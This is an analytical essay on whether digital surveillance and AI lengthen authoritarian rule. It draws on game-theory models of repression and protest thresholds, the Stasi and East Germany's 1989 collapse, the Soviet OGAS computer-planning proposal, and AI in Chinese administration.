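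### A model in which technology helps both sides

New technology also helps the opposition, which can use phones and social media to organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to model what happens when technology makes it easier for the opposition to organise and for the government to repress.

The model covers preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they can organise a protest. The government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into prevention, and the opposition chooses how much, *p*, to put into organising. In the worked example, *r* is also the probability that the government stops the opposition early, and *p* is the probability that the opposition, if not stopped, brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability *p*(1 − *r*). Effort lowers each side's payoff, by *r*²/2*t*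 for the government and *p*²/2*t* for the opposition, where *t* is the level of technology. Better technology makes this loss smaller for any given effort.

Each side then picks its best effort given what it expects from the other. For the government this is *r* = *tp*, so it represses more when it expects a more active opposition. For the opposition it is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*), so it tries less when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations together gives

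*r* = *t*² ÷ (1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t* ÷ (1 + *t*²),

and the probability of downfall is *t* ÷ (1 + *t*²)².

| Level of technology (*t*) | Preventive repression (*r*) | Opposition effort (*p*) | Probability of downfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |

When the level of technology is low, improving it makes the government more likely to fall. Above a level of about 0.58, improving it makes the government less likely to fall. Between 0.58 and 1, the opposition still tries harder as technology improves, but the extra prevention outweighs the added effort. Above 1, opponents expect to be caught and begin to give up.

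The figures depend on the formulas in the example, but Dragu and Lupu prove more generally that better technology always leads to more preventive repression. This holds even if the technology makes things easier only for the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat. They also show that if technology helps only the government, the probability of its downfall falls steadily as the technology improves. A government does best if it can let in the technologies that help it and block those that help only its opponents, and they name China and Russia as countries with well-developed means of doing this.

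The model could explain the weak statistical results. If digital repression grows along with technology, and the risk of collapse first rises and then falls, a study that averages over regimes at both stages could find almost no effect. The fall in protest that Frantz and colleagues found also fits the model's prediction that fewer opposition groups will manage to organise protests.

But we cannot use the model to predict how long any real regime will last. The level of technology has no units, so we cannot say which side of the peak China or Cambodia is on. Repression in the model never makes anyone angry enough to join the opposition. The model also leaves out coups and economic failure, even though protests brought down fewer than a quarter of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017. Nor does it include preference falsification, in which people hide their real political views. Dragu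 and Lupu illustrate this with General Augusto Pinochet of Chile, who lost a referendum on his rule that he had called in 1988, confident of winning.

### Newer scores, and what they leave out about AI

Digital repression has increased since the study's data ended. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the number of countries scoring above the mean for digital repression rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, and the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.16. China, Russia, North Korea, Turkmenistan and Myanmar intensified their repression, and scores also rose in countries with historically low levels, including the United States and Italy. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025), which uses Freedom House's separate ratings, records a fifteenth consecutive year of decline in internet freedom.

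These scores cannot simply be added to the 2020 study. Feldstein's (2026) *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* has eight items, only five of which Frantz and colleagues used. It leaves out their item on state-controlled social media and adds arrests for political posts and false information spread by governments and parties. An average rise of 0.04 is also small, and would be about a twentieth of a standard deviation on the 2020 index.

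Feldstein and Joshi think the spread of AI is a big reason for the increase. They write that a small number of repressive states were the main users of AI in 2021, while even governments with little technical capacity can afford it today. This is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it because none of the questions that Mechkova and colleagues list is about AI, cameras or facial recognition.

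The question about monitoring social media asks how much political content the government watches, not how, so a government that employs thousands of people to read posts gets the same rating as one that watches as much with software. The highest rating is for watching virtually everything. A government already at that level would have little room to score higher after switching to AI, even if it could find opponents faster and at lower cost. If AI does make regimes last longer, an index like this could miss much of the effect.

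Better data may come from a project at the University of Rhode Island. Mark (2025), in *Digital Repression and Governance of Networks and Surveillance (DRAGONS) Dataset*, plans to record individual acts of digital repression, including where each happened, who was responsible and whom it targeted. It will take longer to observe enough collapses. If regimes kept falling at the same rate after 2017, the years to 2025 would add only about 16 collapses to the 35 in the study, and the total would still be less than half the number that the probit estimate would need.

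## East Germany: dense surveillance and sudden collapse

A few dozen collapses can't settle whether surveillance keeps regimes in power, but a single well-documented collapse can show where surveillance fell short. East Germany's is probably the best documented. The Socialist Unity Party (SED) had governed the country, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), since 1949. It had no AI and kept most of its records on paper, but by the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, was the largest in the world relative to population, according to Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi*. The party lost control of the country within about ten weeks in the autumn of 1989.

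### The Stasi at its height

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to the Stasi Records Archive. The collaborators were mostly ordinary citizens who reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends under an alias. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) attributes the 189,000 figure to the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs and gives an earlier estimate of 174,000.

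The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 176 of East Germany's 16 million people, and one informer for every 85. Some popular accounts give one informer for every six or seven people, but that figure includes guesses about how many people passed on information only occasionally.

Stasi officers opened letters, tapped telephones and secretly searched flats. The Stasi Records Archive's *About the archives* lists 111 kilometres of surviving records, including informers' reports and summaries of tapped conversations. About 12 kilometres of these records are index cards from some 5,700 separate indexes. Much of what officers knew about a person was therefore spread across drawers in different offices.

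*The Stasi Files Unveiled* describes how officers moved from watching someone to acting against them. They began with a check on the person, called an OPK, to test a suspicion, find out whether someone was hostile to the state, or vet someone in a position of power. To go further, they opened an operational case, or OV, and had informers befriend the target or exploit an existing friendship. An essential part of such a case was *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Officers spread rumours and arranged failures at work, so that members of a group came to distrust one another and stopped meeting. Dragu and Lupu model this kind of preventive repression.

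East Germany's surveillance seemed to work for a long time. In June 1953 half a million East Germans joined a revolt, which Soviet troops put down. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989 (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). But Soviet troops stayed in the country throughout, so the Stasi wasn't the only possible reason for the quiet.

### The autumn of 1989

In May 1989 Hungary's reformist government began to take down its border fence with Austria. East Germans could holiday in Hungary but not in the West, and on 19 August hundreds of them crossed into Austria during a picnic at the border. On 11 September Hungary let all East Germans through. Others took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague, and in early October trains carried them through Dresden to West Germany. Documents in the Stasi Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, describe how people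 in Dresden who also wanted to leave tried to jump aboard and fought with the police at the main station.

St Nicholas Church in Leipzig had held prayers for peace every Monday since 1982. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. On 2 October security forces brutally attacked a march through the city that the Stasi Mediathek puts at more than 20,000 people.

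In his eyewitness account *Triumph der Gewaltlosigkeit in Leipzig*, Schneider recalls that on the next Monday, 9 October, local officials and police expected violence and prepared for it from early morning. He leaves open whether anyone had given a specific order to shoot. Six well-known citizens, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers.

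Hertle, in *Zur Leipziger Montagsdemonstration vom 9. Oktober 1989*, reconstructs the evening as the interior ministry in Berlin followed it. Tens of thousands of people streamed in from all sides within a quarter of an hour, and between 18:15 and 18:30 more than 70,000 began to move. At 18:35 the district police chief, Straßenburg, got Interior Minister Dickel to agree that his men could limit themselves to protecting themselves. In Hertle's view, the unexpected size of the crowd broke the forces' will to prevent a demonstration. On this account, the authorities gave up a plan to stop the march after it had started, a less deliberate choice than the phrase "the decision not to shoot" suggests.

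The crowd also gave nervous officers little reason to fire. One account in a Bundesarchiv collection of Stasi documents describes protesters raising their arms and calling out "no violence" whenever the police line moved towards them.

The crowds grew quickly after 9 October. The Stasi counted 120,000 marchers in Leipzig on 16 October, and two days later the party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, with Egon Krenz. On 23 October, 200,000 to 250,000 people marched, according to telegraph (1989), an opposition paper. Activists and passers-by formed a chain to protect the Stasi building from the crowd, and hardly any police were visible. The Stasi commanders' *Bericht des Führungsstabes über den Sicherungseinsatz am 4. November 1989* puts the crowd at the East Berlin demonstration on 4 November at 250,000, but later Stasi estimates were twice that. Leipzig's largest demonstration, on 6 November,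 drew more than 300,000 people.

On 9 November a party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told journalists that new rules on travel to the West applied at once. Crowds gathered at the Berlin crossings, and border guards without clear instructions let them through. Citizens first occupied a Stasi office on 4 December, in Erfurt, and stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January. The SED lost power in free elections in March 1990, and in October East Germany became part of the Federal Republic.

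### What the Stasi knew beforehand

After the 1953 revolt took the Stasi by surprise, it set up a unit to evaluate incoming information and brief the minister and the party leadership. In 1989 this unit wrote weekly summaries. Officers in Leipzig watched the Monday prayers closely, and their chief, Manfred Hummitzsch, sent a coded message to Berlin about the march of 2 October, according to the Stasi Mediathek. The Stasi counted 70,000 marchers on 9 October, the same figure historians use today.

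The party leaders had plenty of warning that people were protesting, but less help in understanding what the protests meant. In one weekly report from mid-October, Stasi analysts mentioned the mass demonstrations only in passing and wrote mainly about people trying to leave the country. Emigration was a real problem, but by then the marches were more urgent.

The Stasi's informers were also poorly placed to predict the size of a crowd. Many of them worked inside opposition groups, but those groups did not bring people onto the streets, and breaking up a group of dissidents does little to prevent a march that no group has planned. Opp, Voss and Gern (1995), in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, concluded that nobody had organised the gathering of 9 October. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, had the impression that members of the opposition were much more likely than others to attend, but he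 accepts Opp, Voss and Gern's finding that civic groups did very little to get others to protest. *Uncivil Society*, a history of the 1989 revolutions, treats mobilisation without organisation as the norm across Eastern Europe, with Poland as the exception.

### Kuran's thresholds

Timur Kuran had already proposed preference falsification as an explanation for such surprises. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) discusses the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, all of which astonished both their leaders and the rulers they overthrew. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure.

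In Kuran's model each person has a private sympathy for the opposition, *x*, between 0 and 1, and publicly backs either the government or the opposition. Backing either side brings social rewards, such as approval and a sense of belonging, that grow with the number of people already on it. Hiding one's real opinion has a psychological cost. If *S* is the share of people expected to back the opposition, a person joins the opposition when

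*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* is the reward for backing the opposition, *f* is the reward for backing the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest. The benefit of living under a better government does not appear, because one person has almost no influence on whether that government comes to power. Each person therefore has a threshold, which is the smallest crowd that makes joining worthwhile.

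For example, suppose ten people all dislike their government, and each will protest once a certain number of the others do.

| Situation | Thresholds | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| One person's threshold drops from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Police then detain the person with threshold 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
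| Everyone's threshold drops by up to 2 from the starting point, and police detain one of the three people with threshold 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 9 |

At first, one person protests alone, because nobody else will join a crowd of one. If one other person becomes slightly braver, a second protester comes out, which is enough to bring out a third, and so on until all ten are in the street. Police can prevent this by detaining the one person who would start it, and *Zersetzung* was a way to stop that person. This approach stops working when an outside event, such as the opening of a border, makes everyone braver at once, because several people could then start a protest.

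Kuran also proposed a measure of how close a society is to such a collapse. Suppose nobody publicly backs the opposition now, but its support would settle at 80 per cent if people came to expect it to exceed 50 per cent. He subtracts the expected support needed to start the shift from the size of the shift, which gives a "revolutionary potential" of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If an expectation of 20 per cent were enough to bring everyone over to the opposition, the potential would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The government has unanimous public support in both societies, but the second is much closer to revolution.

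The model explains why people don't foresee revolutions, but it cannot predict when one will happen, because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance. The thresholds are also hard to recover afterwards, because people who join late tend to claim that they always opposed the regime, as the blog *Utopia, You Are Standing in It!* notes in its summary of Kuran's 1991 article on Eastern Europe. A later computer version of the theory, *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, produced cascades that were rare but drew in nearly everyone once they began. It also found that the likelihood of a cascade depends on how much people know about what everyone else is doing.

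### Lohmann's information cascades

Political scientist Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) covers 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people act on what they infer from the actions of others. In her account, people learned from each march because it made public some of what East Germans had privately known about the regime.

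In her theory, a protest changes minds when more people turn out than expected. Ordinary, moderate marchers also give onlookers much better evidence of widespread discontent than well-known dissidents, who always protest. The theory fits well with 9 October, when more than 70,000 people came to a march that the police had expected to stop. It also explains why movements can fade, since even a large crowd can disappoint people who expected a larger one.

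Kuran and Lohmann disagree about why a growing crowd attracts more people. Kuran argues that it makes joining more rewarding, while Lohmann argues that people learn something new from it. We can't determine which is right from turnout figures alone, because either effect would make one Monday's crowd enlarge the next. Both effects probably contributed to the growth of the Leipzig crowds.

In her 1997 article, Lohmann gives an example in which ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three protest. Each person gains 1 if the regime falls and loses between 0 and 1 by protesting, an amount only that person knows. Each protests if this loss is below a cut-off. The cut-off must equal the probability that exactly two of the other nine protest, because one more protester changes the outcome only in that case. Three cut-offs meet this condition: 0, 0.036 and 0.282.

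At a cut-off of 0, nobody protests. At 0.036, the chance that three or more people protest is about 0.5 per cent, and at 0.282 it is about 57 per cent. The grievances and risks are the same in all three cases, which differ only in what people expect of one another. So a secret police force that knew exactly how much everyone hated the regime still could not tell whether a revolt was nearly impossible or more likely than not.

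Opp, replying to Lohmann, argues that her assumptions are unrealistic and that 1990 surveys show protesters overestimated their chance of success. Lohmann objects that people answered the surveys a year after they had won, when it was easy to remember having been confident. That seems a serious problem for any claim about what the marchers believed at the time.

### Other causes

Thresholds can explain why the regime fell so fast, but not why they dropped in 1989 rather than in 1979. The strongest explanation for the timing is the loss of Soviet support. Soviet troops saved the regime from half a million protesters in 1953, but stayed in their barracks in 1989. Moscow had its own troubles, and the New York Review of Books reports that on the day the Wall came down, the Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany and instead heard that the Baltic states were preparing to secede. Still, Soviet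 restraint did not decide how the Leipzig police would behave on 9 October, and Romania's regime, which relied much less on Moscow, fell six weeks after the Wall.

Foreign debt limited what the party could offer. At the end of October 1989 the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, told the leadership that just stopping the debt from growing would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 per cent the following year. The Leipzig crowds already numbered in the hundreds of thousands, so his warning cannot have started the protests, but it meant the party had no money to buy off the protesters. West Germany's central bank later put the net debt at less than half of Schürer's figure, partly because a secretive foreign-trade unit held reserves outside his accounts, so the regime was badly informed about its own finances as well as about its citizens.

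East Germany's economic weakness also came partly from its factories. In *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, Kopstein argues that workers, not the closely watched intellectuals, resisted the regime over the decades, though rarely in political terms. An informer looking for hostile opinions could easily miss this kind of resistance.

Emigration probably hurt the regime more than it helped, since the protests grew as the departures did. It took away many of the people most likely to protest. But abandoning a home is a hard-to-fake sign of discontent, so the thousands leaving through Hungary showed those who stayed how many others were unhappy.

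Loss of belief among officials is harder to establish. Three party secretaries joined the appeal for calm in Leipzig, and Stasi staff in Erfurt did not fight off the citizens who occupied their office. These people may have stopped believing in the party, or they may have seen that it was losing and acted to protect their own futures. In Kuran's account, officials also hide their opinions and join the opposition when that begins to look safer.

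### The lasting cost of informers

Surveillance also did damage that outlasted the regime. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2015), in *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance*, compared East German counties by the number of informers per inhabitant in the 1980s. The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already troubled, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore compared counties on either side of a state border, which were likely to be similar in most respects but could have very different densities of informers. In a separate test, they controlled for all differences between counties that stayed constant over time.

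Counties with more informers had lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification. They also had higher unemployment, fewer self-employed people, fewer patents per head and larger population losses through the 1990s and 2000s. The published version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021), combines the border comparison with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many informers a county had but should not otherwise affect its economy. The instrument is based on how the Stasi organised its administration. The results again showed lower trust in counties with more informers, and also lower incomes.

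All of these outcomes date from after 1990, so they do not prove that informers weakened the GDR's economy while it existed. But people probably began to distrust one another while the informers were still reporting. Cameras and software might do less of this damage if it comes from knowing that a friend may be an informer, but just as much if it comes from knowing that the state is watching. The East German data cannot separate these two causes because informers were the main form of surveillance there.

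### What better data processing would have changed

Modern software would have removed the Stasi's clerical weaknesses. It could have merged the 5,700 card indexes, transcribed the tapped calls and let far fewer people do much of the work of the Stasi's 91,015 employees. Face recognition could have identified most of the 1,200 people at St Nicholas Church on 4 September by the next morning.

Faster identification could have kept the marches of September and early October small, although it would not have stopped people from leaving through Hungary. A crowd protects people partly because the police cannot identify everyone in it, and people who expect the police to visit them at home a week later will want to see a larger crowd before they join. In the ten-person example, if everyone's threshold rises by one after the second row of the table, nobody protests, so a small increase in fear can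 prevent a cascade.

By the evening of 9 October, AI would have helped much less. Software could have identified the 70,000 marchers, but Hertle's account suggests that Straßenburg no longer had people willing to arrest them. A better database would not have restored Soviet protection or paid the debt, though it might have given the leaders an accurate figure for the debt if the trading unit had been willing to share its accounts.

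AI would probably not have revealed the opinions East Germans hid. People who know that software reads their letters have even more reason to write nothing critical in them, so an AI system has less to learn from. Better analysis of mail and phone calls might have picked up signs of discontent that human readers missed. But how many people must be protesting before someone joins them depends partly on what that person expects others to do, and most East Germans could not have said on 1 October 1989 whether they would be marching by the end of the month.

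## Governing by computer: the Soviet planning network and China's AI administration

East Germany's leaders misjudged their foreign debt partly because one of their own trading units kept its reserves off the books. Any government that runs offices and factories from the capital has a similar problem, because it relies on people whose careers depend on what they report. If machines could check those reports, a central government might manage its economy better, keep more of its public content and last longer. Soviet scientists proposed doing this with computers in the 1960s, and the Chinese government is now bringing AI into its administration.

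### Why the centre is badly informed

A factory manager has a target of 100 tractors a year but could make 120. If he makes 120, the ministry may set that as next year's target, and he will lose his bonus the first time a supplier lets him down. He does better to make 103 and report that the factory is at full capacity. The ministry can't easily catch him, since that would take someone who knows the machines as well as he does. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison, 2004) describes the general difficulty that anyone who receives an order and the resources to carry it out is tempted to shirk or steal instead.

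The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that even honest reports would not be enough, because much of the knowledge an economy runs on is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Someone knows that a certain machine stands idle on Thursdays, or that a warehouse has surplus stock. Such facts are scattered among millions of people and soon go out of date. Statistics also hide them by lumping together things that differ in location and quality. A planner may read that a region holds 500 tonnes of steel pipe without learning that half of it is too narrow for the pipeline he wants to build.

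In a market, prices do much to match supply with demand. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to a substitute. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Soviet officials fixed most prices, so a shortage of tin tended to appear as a late delivery or a stopped production line.

Hayek also separated the problem of knowledge from that of calculation. If one mind had all the facts about resources and people's wants, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic, but he thought no single mind could ever have them. A faster computer therefore helps a planner calculate, but it helps with the knowledge problem only if it also brings in facts nobody was reporting before.

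### Glushkov's network

By 1960 about 3 million Soviet officials were trying to keep track of the economy. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017), citing a book by the historian Benjamin Peters, describes a forecast that within 20 years, meeting growth targets would take a bureaucracy as large as the entire working population.

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed using computers for much of this work. His plan became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. About 20,000 mainframes at factories and other production sites would send data to hundreds of regional centres, which would pass it to a hub in Moscow. Authorised workers and managers could enter and look up information, and electronic receipts would eventually replace cash. Glushkov expected the system to cost 20 billion rubles, employ about 300,000 operators and take 30 years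 to complete.

Reynolds dates the blueprint to the late 1950s. But in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, recollections he dictated in 1982, Glushkov says he drew up the network project between 1962 and 1964 at the request of Alexei Kosygin, who became premier in 1964. Glushkov sent the project to the government, which made no decision on it.

Some American officials took Soviet computing seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, could give Moscow "a tremendous advantage" by 1970. But *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a January 1970 census that found only 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Glushkov's plan needed almost four times as many computers as the Soviet Union had.

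Glushkov's proposal reached the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, in 1970. Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had promised to back it, but neither came to the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, instead pushed through a counterproposal that let enterprises install computers without connecting them. Glushkov tried for years to revive the network and died in 1982.

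The ministries had opposed the plan long before that meeting. Each controlled its own branch of industry, and a shared network would have exposed its figures to outsiders and made many of its staff unnecessary. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, Peters blames "mutinous ministries" that were free to pursue their own interest in the status quo. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) describes several other network proposals of the 1960s and 1970s, none of which produced a national system.

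Glushkov's memoir gives an example of ministries resisting direct instructions. His institute had designed a standard management system for a radio plant in Kuntsevo, and he obtained orders that 600 systems under construction in nine ministries must follow the same design. Ministries that had already developed their own systems put the name "Kuntsevo" on them and changed little. Only the Ministry of Machine Building really adopted the standard. Glushkov thought this was because it had started late and had no system of its own to defend.

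### What the ministries built instead

The Soviet government spent heavily on computers in the 1970s, and some local centres and industries benefited from mathematical planning tools, according to Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of Peters's book. But each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others. In Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), the historian Slava Gerovitch writes that the number of documents circulating through the economy then grew from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A manager who wanted to produce an ordinary flat iron had to collect more than 60 signatures.

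The second document count equals about eight a day for every Soviet citizen, including children, so the two figures may not count the same things. Even so, the computers clearly did not fix the underlying problem. Lower officials still exaggerated their results, and accurate information circulated mostly among people who knew and trusted one another.

A connected network might have caught some of the lies. If a steel mill reported sending 100 tonnes and the car plant reported receiving 80, a program with access to both entries would detect the mismatch. Separate ministry systems could not compare records across industries. But even a connected network could check only facts that two parties recorded and had different reasons to distort, so it would not have revealed the tractor factory's spare capacity, which only the manager knew.

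### How much of the collapse was economic?

Soviet growth slowed for two decades before the regime fell. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) gives the following estimates, in per cent a year. Productivity growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of labour, capital and land.

| Period | Output | Labour, capital and land combined | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
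| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Output growth fell by 3.2 points between the 1960s and the early 1980s. Slower growth of inputs accounts for 1.2 of those points and falling productivity for the other 2.0.

The usual explanation for the productivity figures fits Hayek's argument well. Managers had little reason to adopt new methods, because changing over a production line temporarily lowered output and put their bonuses at risk. Research institutes did not know what factories needed. Allen objects that all of this was equally true before 1970, when the Soviet economy was among the fastest-growing in the world. He blames the leadership, which invested very badly once the supply of underemployed rural workers ran out, and diverted research to the military.

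Hayek's supporters can reasonably reply that steelworks and dams are easier to plan than an economy that makes millions of different goods, so the same lack of information would do more damage later. Allen's explanation may also conflict with Hayek's less than it seems to, since leaders who receive false reports are more likely to invest in the wrong things.

A third explanation does not involve information. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, argued that Soviet industry was unusually bad at replacing workers with machines, so each additional machine added less and less. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their statistics that changed the results substantially. Estimates of Soviet waste are also evidence against the information argument. According to a passage quoted on the blog Nintil, studies put the loss from poor resource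 allocation at 10 per cent or less, which makes a country poorer but seems unlikely to bring down its government. Hayek, however, was mainly concerned with how quickly an economy adapts to change, and the amount of waste at one moment is weak evidence of that.

The Soviet economy was slow in the early 1980s but not collapsing. Output was still growing by 2 per cent a year, and the historian Stephen Kotkin, quoted in American Affairs, calls the country of that time "lethargically stable". Harrison (2014), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, dates the collapse from 1990 and reports that real incomes fell by a third in four years, with part of the fall coming after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

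In an earlier version of the same work, Harrison (2002) models the economy as a game between a dictator and a producer. The producer obeys as long as he expects punishment for disobeying. Heavy coercion can keep output high and stable for a long time, partly because of the dictator's reputation for using it. If coercion becomes more expensive and the dictator loses that reputation, producers stop obeying and output drops suddenly. Harrison finds the facts consistent with a collapse triggered by the strikes of 1989. As in Kuran's model of protest, outsiders may see few signs of a collapse until shortly before it happens.

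Reviewers disagree about how much weight Vladislav Zubok's recent history *Collapse* gives to economic causes. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2022), Zubok presents economic strain as the main cause. According to The Hub's *Review of Collapse*, he rejects the idea that the economy was already imploding and blames Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, and his reforms. The two readings are consistent if the economy was weak but survivable in 1985 and Gorbachev's reforms then wrecked it, which is roughly how American Affairs reads the book.

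None of these accounts assigns the economy a numerical share of the blame, which would be hard to calculate because the causes were linked. Slow growth gave Gorbachev his reason to reform, and the reforms loosened the party's controls on factories and republics. The order of events suggests that a ruling party can survive long stagnation but may not survive its own attempt to end it. This agrees with the finding that single-party regimes have tended to fall after a severe contraction, and rarely after merely weak growth.

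### AI in Chinese administration

China's leaders start from a better position than Brezhnev did. Markets set most Chinese prices, so firms learn about a shortage of tin through rising prices, much as Hayek described. But the central leadership still lacks reliable knowledge of what local officials are doing and what citizens think.

City governments have been using software on parts of this problem for about a decade. The best-known platform is Hangzhou's City Brain, which the technology company Alibaba began building in 2016 and first used camera data to adjust traffic lights. Language models arrived in government offices in large numbers in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could run. About a month later, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced about 70 "digital employees" made possible by the new technology, and said that they cut the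 time for checking official documents by 90 per cent. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which names governance as one of six areas for AI and sets a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027.

These are mostly claims and targets from the governments themselves. A district that has just bought a system has good reason to report that it works, and Soviet ministries' reports had the same weakness. Faster document checking also does not necessarily mean better government. Officials can use language models to write reports faster as well as to read them, and the Soviet experience suggests that an office will fill the extra capacity with more paperwork.

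The clearest measurement of technology reducing false reporting in China comes from simple sensors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared reported air pollution in each city just before and just after the central government automated monitoring, which took the readings out of local officials' hands. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of coarse dust and soot, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. The air could not have become so much dirtier overnight, so the earlier reports had probably left out about a quarter of the pollution. Some officials in Xi'an still tampered with the new monitors by stuffing them with cotton gauze to filter the air.

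This result gives limited support to the case for automated government. A sensor can replace an official's report on something physical and easy to define, but it cannot measure whether a school teaches well or a court is fair.

Nobody has a good measure of how administrative AI affects public approval. A resident may like a quicker permit but dislike the record it leaves. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that citizens who know the state is watching may trust it less, and cites research linking lower trust to more protest. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened in China on any scale.

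### Does AI remove the handicap of central rule?

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known case that AI might favor centralized regimes. He argued that twentieth-century dictatorships lost partly because they tried to gather all information and power in one place and could not process the information. Machine learning improves with more data, so this concentration may now become an advantage. For example, he argued, a government that forced every citizen to hand over genetic and medical records would have a great advantage in medical research over countries that protect privacy.

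The medical example works well because genetic data doesn't depend on people telling the government the truth. Officials and citizens do lie to it, and *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) bases its reply on this. It argues that democracies have elections, courts and a free press to expose mistakes, while an autocracy that trains its systems on distorted data will get its own errors back in a form that seems more authoritative because it comes from a computer. If police watch one district more closely, for example, they record more offences there, and a program trained on those records will send still more police. To the ruler, this looks like independent confirmation that the district has more crime.

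Both arguments can be right about different kinds of information. Payments, electricity use, satellite images and traffic are hard to fake at scale, and software that combines them could expose many false reports. Glushkov had no such data. AI could also help with Hayek's problem, since phones and sensors record particular circumstances that no statistician ever collected. It is much worse at inferring what people would do under different rules, or what they think but do not say. The pollution monitors also show that officials interfere with measurements once their careers depend on them.

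The strongest reason to expect AI to lengthen a regime's life comes from Gorbachev's experience. He allowed more open criticism partly to find out what officials were hiding, but this also let people attack the party itself. A ruler who could use AI to find out about failing factories and corrupt mayors without permitting criticism would not need to take that risk, and so would avoid one of the ways the Soviet party lost control. But the ruler might still fail to act on bad news, and the subordinates who design and run the systems and summarise their output would still have reason to soften it.

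### Control against growth

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks China's rulers have found a workable compromise between control and economic success. She explains the argument of her book *Autocracy 2.0* in an interview, Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*. She starts from the "king's dilemma" that Samuel Huntington described in the 1960s. The repression and corruption that keep a ruler in control also discourage growth and innovation, so a ruler seems to have to choose between control and economic success.

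Lind argues that China chose a middle course, which she calls smart authoritarianism. The regime permits universities, private firms, some private media and civil society groups because innovation needs them, but it supervises them all. Chinese leaders studied this approach in Singapore, which had become rich while its ruling party kept power. Lee Kuan Yew, who led that party for decades, visited China several times to advise them. Lind builds on other researchers' finding that autocracies with controlled versions of such institutions last longer.

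The compromise slows growth somewhat. Lind argues that when Xi Jinping, China's leader, adopts a policy that will hurt the economy, he knows it will and accepts the loss. Her account therefore depends on Xi having a fair idea of how large the loss is. If local officials exaggerate growth and hide trouble, control may be reducing growth by more than he realises.

A loss of growth matters more when the economy is growing slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that tight control reduces annual growth by 2 percentage points. If growth falls from 9 to 7 per cent, incomes take about ten years to double instead of eight, a difference few people would notice. If it falls from 3 to 1 per cent, they take 70 years instead of 23. The same policy that would barely reduce public approval of a fast-growing regime could therefore remove most of the improvement in incomes that a slow-growing one can offer.

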